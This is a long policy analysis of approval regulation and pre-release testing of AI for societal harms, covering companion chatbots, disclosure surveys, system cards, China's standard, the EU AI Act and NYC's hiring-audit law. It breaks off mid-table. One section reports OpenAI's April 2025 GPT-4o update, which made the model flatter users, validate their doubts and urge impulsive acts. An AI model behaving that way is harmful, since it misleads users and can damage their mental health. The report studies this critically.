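The objection is weaker for companion apps, because a regulator can control how they reach the public. Most Americans get their apps from Apple or Google, and Bernstein would make both companies remove companions that break the rules, wherever the maker is based. The government could also cut off payments, as it has done with online gambling. Websites would be harder to block, and a skilled user could still run a companion on a home computer, but probably far fewer teenagers would come across one.

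A new agency would also need experts, and it would start with none. By comparison, US agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell. Guha and colleagues advise against creating an AI super-agency, partly because they think a single licensing body would struggle to use the knowledge that regulators in fields such as medicine already have.

*Certified Safe* expects the workload to be manageable because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. An agency that approved finished products would need many more staff, since far more companies can build a companion app than can train the model underneath it. But an agency that reviewed only models would miss harms that arise from a product's design. Congress could limit the number of product applications by covering only companions that minors can use, or only those with many users.

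Fees from applicants could help pay the new regulator's staff, as they do at the FDA. By one 2022 estimate, fees funded 65 percent of the FDA's work. The AI Now Institute warns that the fees give companies leverage over the FDA, because the agency negotiates with them over how it will use the money and reports to them on whether it met its deadlines. Congress could reduce such leverage over the new regulator by setting the fees itself and giving companies no say in how the regulator spends them.

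### When the test misses the harm

A regulator may also demand the wrong test. Guha and colleagues call this regulatory mismatch, and one of their examples is the four-fifths rule for spotting discrimination in hiring. Many companies now design their hiring algorithms to meet the rule, commonly by discarding information that correlates with race or sex. If that information best predicted job performance, the algorithm becomes less accurate and arguably no fairer. A regulator that made the rule a condition of approval would give every company a reason to discard such information.

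A licensing law can apply too late if its trigger is poorly chosen. In 2023 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham proposed to license dominant technology platforms and make them reduce risks such as discrimination and addictive behaviour. Their bill covered societal harm more directly than most, but it applied only to companies that already had very many users. As Guha and colleagues note, OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so a company can have a large effect before it meets such a threshold.

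Privacy and fairness can also conflict. Differential privacy, which protects individuals by adding random noise to data, can hide the racial disparities that a bias test is meant to detect. An agency responsible for both would have to decide how much of one to give up for the other. Developers already make such choices, mostly in private, but a regulator would at least have to explain its choice.

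### Where the case is strongest

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that approval regulation suits frontier models yet. A drug regulator can usually tell what the product is, who makes it and whether the company has run a trial. It also has a good idea of what might go wrong. Liver damage, for example, has known signs, and drug trials are often large enough to estimate its frequency. Frontier AI has no comparable indicators of catastrophic risk. Carpenter and Ezell consider this perhaps the greatest obstacle to approval regulation, along with the difficulty of enforcing tests and limits on release.

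Testers are also likely to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators stress-tested financial institutions but did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

Even so, Carpenter and Ezell think that regulators could overcome these obstacles with experience. Under a 1906 law, the US government could remove most dangerous drugs only after they were on sale, and it did not begin reviewing new drugs before sale until the 1930s. Officials could likewise learn what to measure by first enforcing lighter rules for AI. The danger of waiting is that the first catastrophe might be too severe to recover from. That worry applies less to most societal harms, which build up gradually, but people would still be hurt in the meantime.

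Most of these doubts concern general-purpose models and catastrophic risk. A companion chatbot for minors is much more like a drug, because it has a known maker and a definite use, and the regulator knows several of the harms to look for. Dependence is probably common enough to show up in a trial with a few hundred teenagers, if researchers can agree on how to measure it.

A trial is much less useful for rare harms. If nobody in a trial of 3,000 teenagers attempts suicide because of the chatbot, a standard statistical rule puts the upper limit on the true rate at about one in a thousand, or about a thousand attempts among a million users. Approval would therefore have to come with the incident reports and recall powers that Bernstein wants.

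Delaying a companion app would probably do less harm than delaying a cancer drug, but it would still do some. Bernstein cites a study of students who used the companion app Replika, in which 3 percent said the app had halted their suicidal thoughts. The case for requiring approval is about as strong for therapy chatbots as for companion apps, but the FDA already has the power to refuse approval for therapy chatbots. Hiring tools are easier to test than either, but an amendment to employment law could require those tests without a new agency.

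The case is weakest for general-purpose models. A regulator could reasonably make developers test them for bias and leaks of personal data. But if it refused approval because a model ranked job applicants unfairly, it would also keep the model from hospitals, schools and programmers who did not plan to use it for hiring.

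## Do companies test for societal harm when no law requires it?

Supporters of voluntary commitments assume that companies will look for societal harm without being forced to, and supporters of a new regulator assume that they will not. Outsiders can only partly check who is right, because they can read what companies publish about their tests but rarely see unpublished tests.

### What developers publish

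Reuel and colleagues conducted the fullest survey of published tests, grading their 186 release reports and 248 later sources from 0 to 3 on each of the seven base-level categories. A report scored 0 if it contained nothing on a category and 1 if it contained only a vague remark, such as that the company checks for bias. It scored 2 if it gave a concrete result but little explanation of the method, and 3 if it gave enough detail for readers to understand or repeat the test.

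On a scale where 0 means no mention and 1 means a vague one, first-party reports averaged 0.77 and third-party reports 2.64. Companies' reports at release averaged only 0.56. Companies sometimes gave more detail after release. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5, for example, came out a year and a half after the model.

The table shows how many of the 186 release reports had nothing on each category, and how the average score changed during 2025.

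| Category | Release reports with nothing on it | Average score, April to June 2025 | Average score, July to September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias and representational harms | 67% | 0.32 | 1.09 |
| Sensitive content | 50% | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| Disparate performance | 65% | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 0.27 | 0.55 |
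| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only 15 of the 186 reports (8.06 percent) covered the people who label data and screen content, and none of the third-party sources did.

Reporting on bias and environmental costs had been falling. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. The average for bias fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025. Some quarters include only four or five models, so the averages fluctuate, but reporting also declined within individual companies. Meta published detailed bias results with OPT and the first two versions of Llama, but only vague remarks with its most recent release in the survey.

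Scores for bias, sensitive content and privacy then recovered somewhat in the third quarter of 2025. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so a few careful developers could account for much of the improvement.

Scores also differed widely between developers. Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, while xAI scored zero in every category for all three of its models. Anthropic's average was low partly because its reports had nothing on energy or labour. Anthropic scored better than OpenAI on sensitive content and slightly worse on bias.

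The survey's main limitation is that it measures only the testing that developers publish. A company that ran fifty bias tests and published none would score zero. A high score also doesn't mean that a test was good, because the researchers graded only how fully a report described it.

The comparison with third parties is also somewhat unfair to developers. Apart from public leaderboards, the researchers mostly limited their search for outside evaluations to peer-reviewed papers, which reviewers expect to explain their methods. They also found these papers by searching for each harm by name, so academics who had never studied privacy were left out of the privacy scores, whereas a developer's report lost marks for every harm it omitted. The gap between 0.77 and 2.64 probably exaggerates how much more diligent outsiders are, but the developers' scores are low even without the comparison.

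### Why developers leave harms out

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who develop, run or oversee evaluations. Five worked for companies, two for non-profits, two at universities and one for a civil society group. Their answers suggest that some tests are never run, rather than run but not published. One company employee said evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

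The same employee said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that, given the political climate, "it's something we downplay". The interviews took place in September and October 2025, after the Trump administration told NIST to remove diversity, equity and inclusion from its guidance on AI risk. Another company employee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad.

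Fear of embarrassment can also lead companies to test. An academic said that companies focus on toxic output because it threatens their reputations more than bias or unequal performance does. This fits the survey, in which developers covered sensitive content more often than any other category. A chatbot that insults a customer can make the news the same day, but slightly worse answers in Bengali may go unnoticed for years.

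Some interviewees explained the gaps by saying that good tests do not exist for many of these harms, that designing them takes a lot of time, and that some organisations lack the staff. These are reasonable explanations for thin reporting on privacy and labour, but they explain much less about thin reporting on environmental impacts, which developers used to report in more detail.

The study covered ten people, whom the researchers found through their own contacts and referrals, so it cannot show how common any of these motives is. But the remark about regulation deserves some weight, because an employee has little reason to invent a story in which the company avoids testing.

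### How companies scored on their White House promises

The survey covered many developers that had never promised to test for anything. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied only companies that had made commitments: the fifteen that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside red-teamers, and searched for answers in what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 76 percent of the answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

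The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 percent, and Apple scored lowest with 13.3 percent.

Two of the questions bear directly on testing for societal harm. One was whether a company's red-teaming had covered every kind of risk listed in the commitments, including societal risks, weapons and hacking. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence that theirs had. The other fourteen companies may have tested for some societal harms, but the public could not confirm that they had tested for everything they promised.

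The other question was whether a company empowered its trust and safety team, the staff who deal with abuse and harm to users. Of the companies scored, which included OpenAI, only Google and Inflection earned this point, partly because they had made their teams' assessments part of the pre-launch process.

Wang and colleagues scored what companies disclosed, so their results have the same weakness as the survey's. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, but a company that kept the others without disclosing it would have lost points. The scoring was generous elsewhere. Several companies got full marks for watermarking audio and images although they made no models that produce either. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

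The scores also cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behavior. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 percent, compared with 44.6 percent for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fit the commitments better.

### Late and missing system cards

The promise to report publicly is the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a system card is available on launch day. In spring 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, called this an apparent violation of promises to the US government and at international summits. Fortune reported that Google had labelled the release a "preview" and published a card three weeks later that one governance expert called "meager".

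OpenAI released GPT-4.1 the same April without a system card. A spokesperson said it was not a frontier model and would not get a separate card. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, then its most advanced model, without a card. The company said it had run its own tests (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

There is weaker evidence of a similar gap in 2026. gentic.news' *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro Released Without Safety Evaluations, Raising Alarm* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a complaint that OpenAI's most powerful model had no system card of its own. The complaint was about biology and hacking, not societal harm. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 Pro is the same model as GPT-5.5 but uses more computing power for each answer. OpenAI therefore generally treats the standard version's results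 as "strong proxies" and tests Pro separately only where the difference could matter.

None of this proves that the companies skipped the tests, and the reason for not testing Pro twice is fairly sensible. But each company decides what counts as a preview, a frontier model or a variant. These labels also have little to do with societal harm, since a teenager can become just as attached to a cheap model as to the most advanced one. OpenAI first offered GPT-4.1 to developers building their own products, and one of them could well have been making a companion chatbot.

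### The GPT-4o update

A company can also run many tests and still miss a societal harm, as OpenAI did in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this could endanger users' mental health and make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

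OpenAI trains its models by having a model write many answers, scoring them, and adjusting the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor flattery because people often prefer to hear that they are right. OpenAI believes that this score and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

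Before launch, the update went through the company's usual checks:

| Check | What it looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Skill at maths, coding and chat, as well as personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Not reported separately |
| A/B test, in which a small share of users get the new version | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |
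| Hands-on trials by experienced staff | Whether the model's behaviour seemed right | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI's pre-launch tests did not measure sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. Some hands-on testers were uneasy about the model's tone and style, though none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' impressions against the good scores, and it launched the update because users in the A/B test had liked it. It later admitted this was "the wrong call". An A/B test that measures user approval is a poor way to detect flattery, because a flattering model should do well on it.

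The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or a troubling personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B test looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early, and to explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones. It had not announced this update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle.

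OpenAI began withdrawing the update within four days and published a candid account of its mistakes without an order from a regulator. Supporters of voluntary testing can fairly cite this response, which was probably faster than any agency's would have been. But OpenAI discovered the problem by watching the public use the model. It had no test for this harm, even though it had every advantage that supporters of voluntary commitments attribute to developers, including expert staff, usage data and research on the harm itself.

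### Tests for reliance, mental health and bias since 2025

OpenAI has since built some of the missing tests. It said in its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and cut the share of ChatGPT's answers that fell short of the company's standards by 65 to 80 percent. It introduced separate tests for mental health and for emotional reliance, which it defined in terms of unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT.

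According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, the share of answers that met OpenAI's standards rose from 50 to 97 percent for emotional reliance and from 27 to 92 percent for psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms. The company evidently could improve quickly once it measured the problem, but the lower scores belonged to a version of GPT-5 that had already been ChatGPT's default model in August. Windows Central also cited OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be 750,000 people among 500 million users.

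It is hard to say how voluntary this work was. No statute required it, but the FTC had asked OpenAI in September 2025 how it tested for harm to teenagers, and the company was facing a wrongful-death lawsuit over a teenager who had used ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release* reports that OpenAI denied responsibility but promised to respond better to users in crisis. But even before the FTC's request, OpenAI had said at the launch of GPT-5 that it was working on better tests for emotional distress.

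By 2026 OpenAI was publishing such results with major releases. In its newer tests, a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and adapts to its replies. OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with company policies. These tests can reveal problems that appear only after many exchanges, and they are closer than single-question tests to how a lonely person would use a companion chatbot.

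OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the August 2026 update, reports that the new GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than the model it replaced in simulated conversations about self-harm. The share of messages that broke the policy tripled, from 3.3 to 9.9 percent, a statistically significant increase. The conversations were deliberately difficult, so these are not the rates in ordinary use.

OpenAI released the model anyway. It said experiments with live users had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and it promised to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. As with GPT-4o, the company gave reassuring results from real users more weight than a warning. This time, though, it had looked for harmful responses and not just approval, and it published the bad score on the day of release. It gave no pass mark with the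 scores, so readers cannot tell what result would have stopped the launch.

The same card was OpenAI's first to include dedicated tests for users under 18. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.921 out of 1 on emotional reliance and 0.808 on eating disorders, again on hard cases. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the company's next model did better on all six tests for teenagers and in the simulated conversations about self-harm, mental health and reliance. OpenAI trains that model not to present itself to teenagers as a substitute for real relationships, which is close to what Bernstein wants a regulator to require of companion apps.

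Anthropic tests for many of the same harms. One of its 2026 system cards has sections on suicide and self-harm, disordered eating, child safety, social bias and election integrity. With Claude Opus 5, it introduced a longer, multi-turn test of election integrity, on which it reported fewer failures than for the previous model.

Both companies also test for bias. OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 include an evaluation called first-person fairness, which tests whether the model treats users differently because of who they seem to be. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test of whether a model treats opposing political views equally well, and reports results for six models. Political pressure may have contributed to this test, since the administration that discouraged work on diversity wanted AI to be ideologically neutral.

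Anthropic has published bad results too. Its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models responded worse than earlier ones in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic said it had largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Anthropic described the results of its standard safety tests on the later Mythos 5.1 as mixed.

A new system prompt protects people who use Anthropic's own site. But a company that licenses the model for a companion app writes its own prompt, so its app may have the weaker behaviour without that protection. The safety of its teenage users would then depend on whether the company had read the system card and run its own tests.

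*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a critique by the Norwegian research institute Simula, argues that Anthropic understated how serious its safety regressions were. It also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. The analysis depended on documentation that both companies had published.

These cards are good evidence that some companies now test for dependence and mental health before release. The survey by Reuel and colleagues would show little of this change because it stopped in autumn 2025 and had no category for emotional reliance. But the evidence comes mainly from two developers, which choose their own tests and write the policies that define a failure. Good scores on these tests also may not mean less harm to real people.

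Makers of companion apps are largely missing from this evidence. Reuel and colleagues excluded models that developers had adapted for a particular use, and Wang and colleagues scored only companies that had signed the White House commitments. Neither study can show whether Character.AI or Replika tests a new persona on anyone before teenagers can use it.

### What would settle the question

The missing evidence is in the companies' internal files. For a sample of launches, an investigator would need a list of every test the company ran, with its date and result, and a record of who decided to release each model and why. The dates matter because a company may run a test only after complaints begin. The investigator could then compare the list with each model's published system card.

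A disclosure law that named bias and dependence would make most of the evidence public if companies have run many unpublished tests for those harms. If they have run few, the law would mostly produce short reports, and legislators who wanted evidence would have to require the tests themselves. The remark that companies test when "regulation forces us" suggests that they have run few, at least for bias. But OpenAI disclosed its testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update only after withdrawing it, so a company may know more than it publishes at launch.

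Reuel and colleagues planned to ask their interviewees about evaluations that companies had run but not reported, but ten anonymous interviews could not give a reliable count. The FTC's study of seven chatbot companies, expected in 2027, should give a more reliable one, because the companies must answer the FTC's questions about testing and include the maker of Character.AI.

The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI could look into this sooner if the companies agreed to add societal harm to the evaluators' work and let them publish what they found. Lawsuits may also force companies to make some records public, but mostly from launches that went badly, so the records would show little about how companies usually test.

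## Do legal mandates produce real tests?

Laws in China, the European Union and New York City require companies to test algorithms or assess their risks before releasing or using them, and all of these laws cover at least some societal harms. Companies in China put a thousand or more test questions to a chatbot before launch, while most employers in New York City have published no test results.

### China: a test with pass marks

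China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, an article by the pseudonymous Bit Wise in the newsletter ChinaTalk, reports that in practice this covers nearly all public chatbots and image generators. Companies offering these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator.

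The details of how to do the assessment are in technical standards, not in the Measures. Since November 2025, the main standard has been *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025). Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei were among the companies that helped draft it. It lists 31 risks in five groups.

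| Group | Number of risks | Examples | Minimum test questions for each risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, harm to the national image, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright infringement, disclosure of trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Loss of privacy, defamation, harm to physical or mental health | 20 |
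| Failures in sensitive services, such as counselling | 2 | Grossly inaccurate answers, unhelpful answers | 20 |

The assessment begins with the training data and ends with the finished model:

1. The company samples each source of training data before collecting from it, and again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not use the source.
2. It filters all the data, then checks at least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images, by hand. At least 96 percent must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and there the figure must be 98 percent.
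3. It writes at least 2,000 test questions that cover all 31 risks and every language the service supports, and updates them at least monthly.
4. It puts at least 1,000 of these questions, chosen at random, to the model, and people judge the answers. It also runs a test of the same size in which software judges them. Each time, at least 90 percent of the answers must be free of all 31 risks.
5. It tests what the model refuses to discuss, using at least 300 questions from each of two further sets. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer and at most 5 percent of those it should.

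The last step stops a company from passing with a chatbot that avoids every sensitive subject. The questions the model should answer include some about China's political system, its history, gender, age and health.

Many of the listed risks are political speech. A chatbot that criticised the Communist Party could fail for subversion or for harming the national image, and the government treats both as safety problems. The standard also requires more work on these risks than on most others. Companies must keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords, including at least 200 for each risk in the first group and 100 for each kind of discrimination, but the standard sets no minimum for privacy or mental health. Zou and Zhang write that the Measures particularly target the safety and security of information content. ChinaTalk's *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard*, which explains an earlier version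 of the rules, similarly found that the checks on training data focused on content control.

Still, the standard covers discrimination, privacy and mental health, and sets a pass mark, which few laws do. Its weakness is that one pass mark applies to all 31 risks together. Two of the risks concern privacy and personal information, so a company could include only 40 questions on them among its 2,000. A model that failed all 40 would typically lose two percentage points and could still pass easily. It could not pass if it failed every question on discrimination, because there must be at least 450 of those. But testers judge each answer separately. If a model gave women's job applications slightly lower marks than men's, each answer might look acceptable, and only comparing the two groups would reveal the problem.

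In addition to doing its own testing, the company gives provincial officials test accounts before launch, according to the lawyers whom Bit Wise interviewed between April and June 2024. The officials or their contractors then question the model themselves. If they dislike its behaviour, the company retrains it and they test it again, sometimes for several rounds. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but some companies may be stuck in this loop for a long time.

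Scholars have disagreed about whether this is a registration or licensing scheme. Bit Wise's account supports the second view, since officials can keep a product offline until they are satisfied. The evidence is fairly old, though, and the lawyers contradicted one another on some points, such as whether provincial offices run their own tests or just forward documents to Beijing.

By August 2024, 190 models had completed the process. By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had done so, including 133 added in the previous two months, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had completed a simpler registration because they directly use a model that had already completed the full process. The approval requirement has evidently not stopped Chinese companies from launching many products.

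It is much harder to say whether the products are safer. The CAC publishes the names of services it approves, but not their test results or the names of those it holds back. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, the Georgetown University research group that translated the 2025 standard, thinks it is unclear whether officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly. Officials still find many problems after release. In a campaign against AI misuse, they dealt with more than 2,400 websites and apps, some hosting AI characters with sexually explicit dialogue or other content harmful to minors, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). This doesn't prove that the tests failed, because people can misuse an approved tool and some of the apps may never have filed.

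China has since extended its rules to dependence, with regulations on AI companions that took effect on 15 July 2026. Guo's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026) reports that they forbid services from flattering users excessively, inducing emotional dependence or damaging users' real relationships, and that they provide for security assessments and algorithm filing. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), a companion must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and intervene when it detects signs of dependence. By the day the rules took effect, the operators of three of the largest Chinese chatbots, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had announced that they were suspending the chatbots' AI agent features.

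These rules cover companion chatbots for teenagers, which most American and European laws do not. They ban inducing dependence but do not yet provide a test for it. Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the institute that led the drafting of the 2025 standard, told Guo that the government still needed to develop supporting standards. Of the 133 services that completed filing in September and October, only one was a companion chatbot of this kind.

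### The European Union: self-certification, mostly postponed

The EU's AI Act relies much more on companies' own judgement. It treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves a listed purpose, such as hiring, grading students, scoring credit or deciding who gets public benefits. AI in some products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices, is also high-risk. Discrimination is a central concern of these rules.

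Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. It has to identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, examine its data for bias, and test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. It records the results in a technical file, signs a declaration that the system complies, and attaches the CE mark, which is also used on products such as toys. For nearly all the listed purposes, no outsider checks the assessment before the sale. The main exception is biometric identification, and even there the provider can do the assessment itself if it follows approved standards. Medical devices and similar products are usually assessed by an outside body under older laws.

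This is self-certification. National authorities can later ask for the file, order a company to withdraw the system, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Careful enforcement could make providers take the duty seriously. But the Act does not specify, for instance, how much a hiring tool's scores for men and women may differ. The provider has to decide that unless a technical standard sets the limit.

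The European standards bodies missed deadlines for those standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a briefing updated in October 2026. They published the first that month, on how companies should organise quality management, and were still developing the rest. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the law, so without standards it has to guess what an authority will accept.

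Partly for this reason, and partly under pressure from industry, the EU postponed the rules in mid-2026 through amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including some forms of manipulation |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
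| 2 December 2026 | Further bans added by the amendments |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for systems with a listed high-risk purpose, originally due in August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for AI in regulated products, originally due in August 2027 |

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real". She thinks they mainly gave Brussels more time. People who want stricter testing think the Act demands too little, but they can agree with her about the delay. More than two years after the Act became law, nobody can say whether its conformity assessments produce good bias tests, because companies don't have to carry out the assessments yet.

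Some organisations that use high-risk systems will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before first use. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, banks that score borrowers, and insurers that price life and health policies. The organisation must describe how it will use the system, whom the system could harm, who will supervise it and what will happen if it goes wrong, and then notify the national authority. A bank knows its borrowers better than the software's maker does, so its assessment could catch problems that the maker missed. But the assessment, like Canada's questionnaire for government departments, may involve no measurement.

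These requirements would not normally apply to a companion chatbot for teenagers, since friendship is not on the list of high-risk purposes. The Act does ban both manipulative techniques that cause significant harm and the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of their age. That ban could apply to a chatbot that manipulates teenagers into staying online, but it doesn't require the maker to run any particular test.

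### Societal risks in the Code of Practice

The Act has separate rules for the largest general-purpose models. A developer whose model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, a tenth of California's threshold, must normally evaluate the model, have testers attack it, and assess and reduce its "systemic risks". The Act defines these risks broadly enough to cover serious effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so on paper they include large-scale discrimination and widespread damage to mental health, which the American disclosure laws leave out.

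The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but the duties are binding either way. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

The code names four risks that every signatory with a model of this size must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For these, the developer must gather evidence, run evaluations, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and report to the European AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models. It must also bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions.

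The code protects less strongly against societal risks than against the four risks it names. The developer must consider risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public mental health. The developer lists the risks its model might pose, then considers whether each one is systemic, based on factors such as how fast the harm could spread and whether it comes from the model's advanced capabilities. If the developer concludes that a risk is systemic, it must test for it as thoroughly as for the named four. Otherwise, the code does not require it to test for that risk.

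A developer could thus decide that stereotypes in its model are a real problem but not a systemic one, perhaps because much smaller models have the same fault. The AI Office could challenge that decision, but to get a test for bias, it would first have to argue successfully that the bias is a systemic risk. It wouldn't have to do this for biological weapons, because they are already on the code's list.

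Of the risks the code names, harmful manipulation is the closest to the dependence that companion chatbots can cause. The code describes it mainly as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at people who make important decisions. That description fits a model that could run a propaganda campaign more clearly than one that tells each of a million lonely users not to log off, though a developer that took the risk seriously could read it to cover both.

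The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It could not use its enforcement powers, which include fines of up to 3 percent of turnover, until August 2026. Developers send their full reports to the office and not to the public, so outsiders will struggle to tell how many developers have treated a societal risk as systemic. The European Parliament's briefing adds that following the code does not earn developers the presumption of compliance that following an official standard would, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not yet requested such standards for general-purpose models.

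### TikTok Lite

The Digital Services Act, another European law, has already made a company withdraw a product feature because of its possible effects on mental health. The act requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose, including risks to fundamental rights, elections, children and users' mental wellbeing. They must do this every year and before launching any feature "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks, but the law does not specify what test to use.

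In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users earned points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and could exchange the points for rewards such as Amazon vouchers. On 17 April the European Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to produce the risk assessment it should have done before the launch, and TikTok missed the deadline.

On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings. It was concerned that the rewards could be addictive, particularly for children, and said it intended to suspend them across the EU while it investigated. Two days later TikTok suspended the programme voluntarily. On 5 August the Commission accepted the company's commitment to withdraw the rewards from the EU permanently and not to launch another programme that would get around the withdrawal. The commitment is legally binding, so the Commission could fine TikTok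 for breaking it without first proving that the rewards were addictive.

The feature was off the market within weeks of its launch, which is quick for a regulator. It helped that the Commission already knew the law applied to TikTok, had the power to order a suspension, and was willing to use it. The duty to assess risk in advance also simplified the case, because the Commission could begin by asking for a document that should already have existed and didn't have to wait for evidence that teenagers had become addicted.

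But the case did not produce a good test. TikTok faced questions only after launch. The Commission closed the case without deciding whether the rewards were addictive, and no one had to run an experiment to find out. Companies can learn from the decision that they should have an assessment ready, but not what it should measure.

The Commission has moved more slowly against features that users already had. It opened a broader investigation of TikTok in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding that the company had not adequately assessed how features such as infinite scrolling and autoplay could harm users' wellbeing. It is probably easier to make a company drop a new rewards scheme in two countries than redesign the app that earns its money.

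The Digital Services Act would not normally cover companion apps either. Most are far too small, and an app that offers only private one-on-one chats with an AI does not meet the law's definition of a platform.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City did almost the reverse, with an exact test and a weak enforcer. Since July 2023, the city has enforced a law that bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it on them.

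The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. As under the four-fifths rule, the ratio compares a group's selection rate with the highest group's. Suppose that a tool screens 300 applicants and recommends 110 for interview:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
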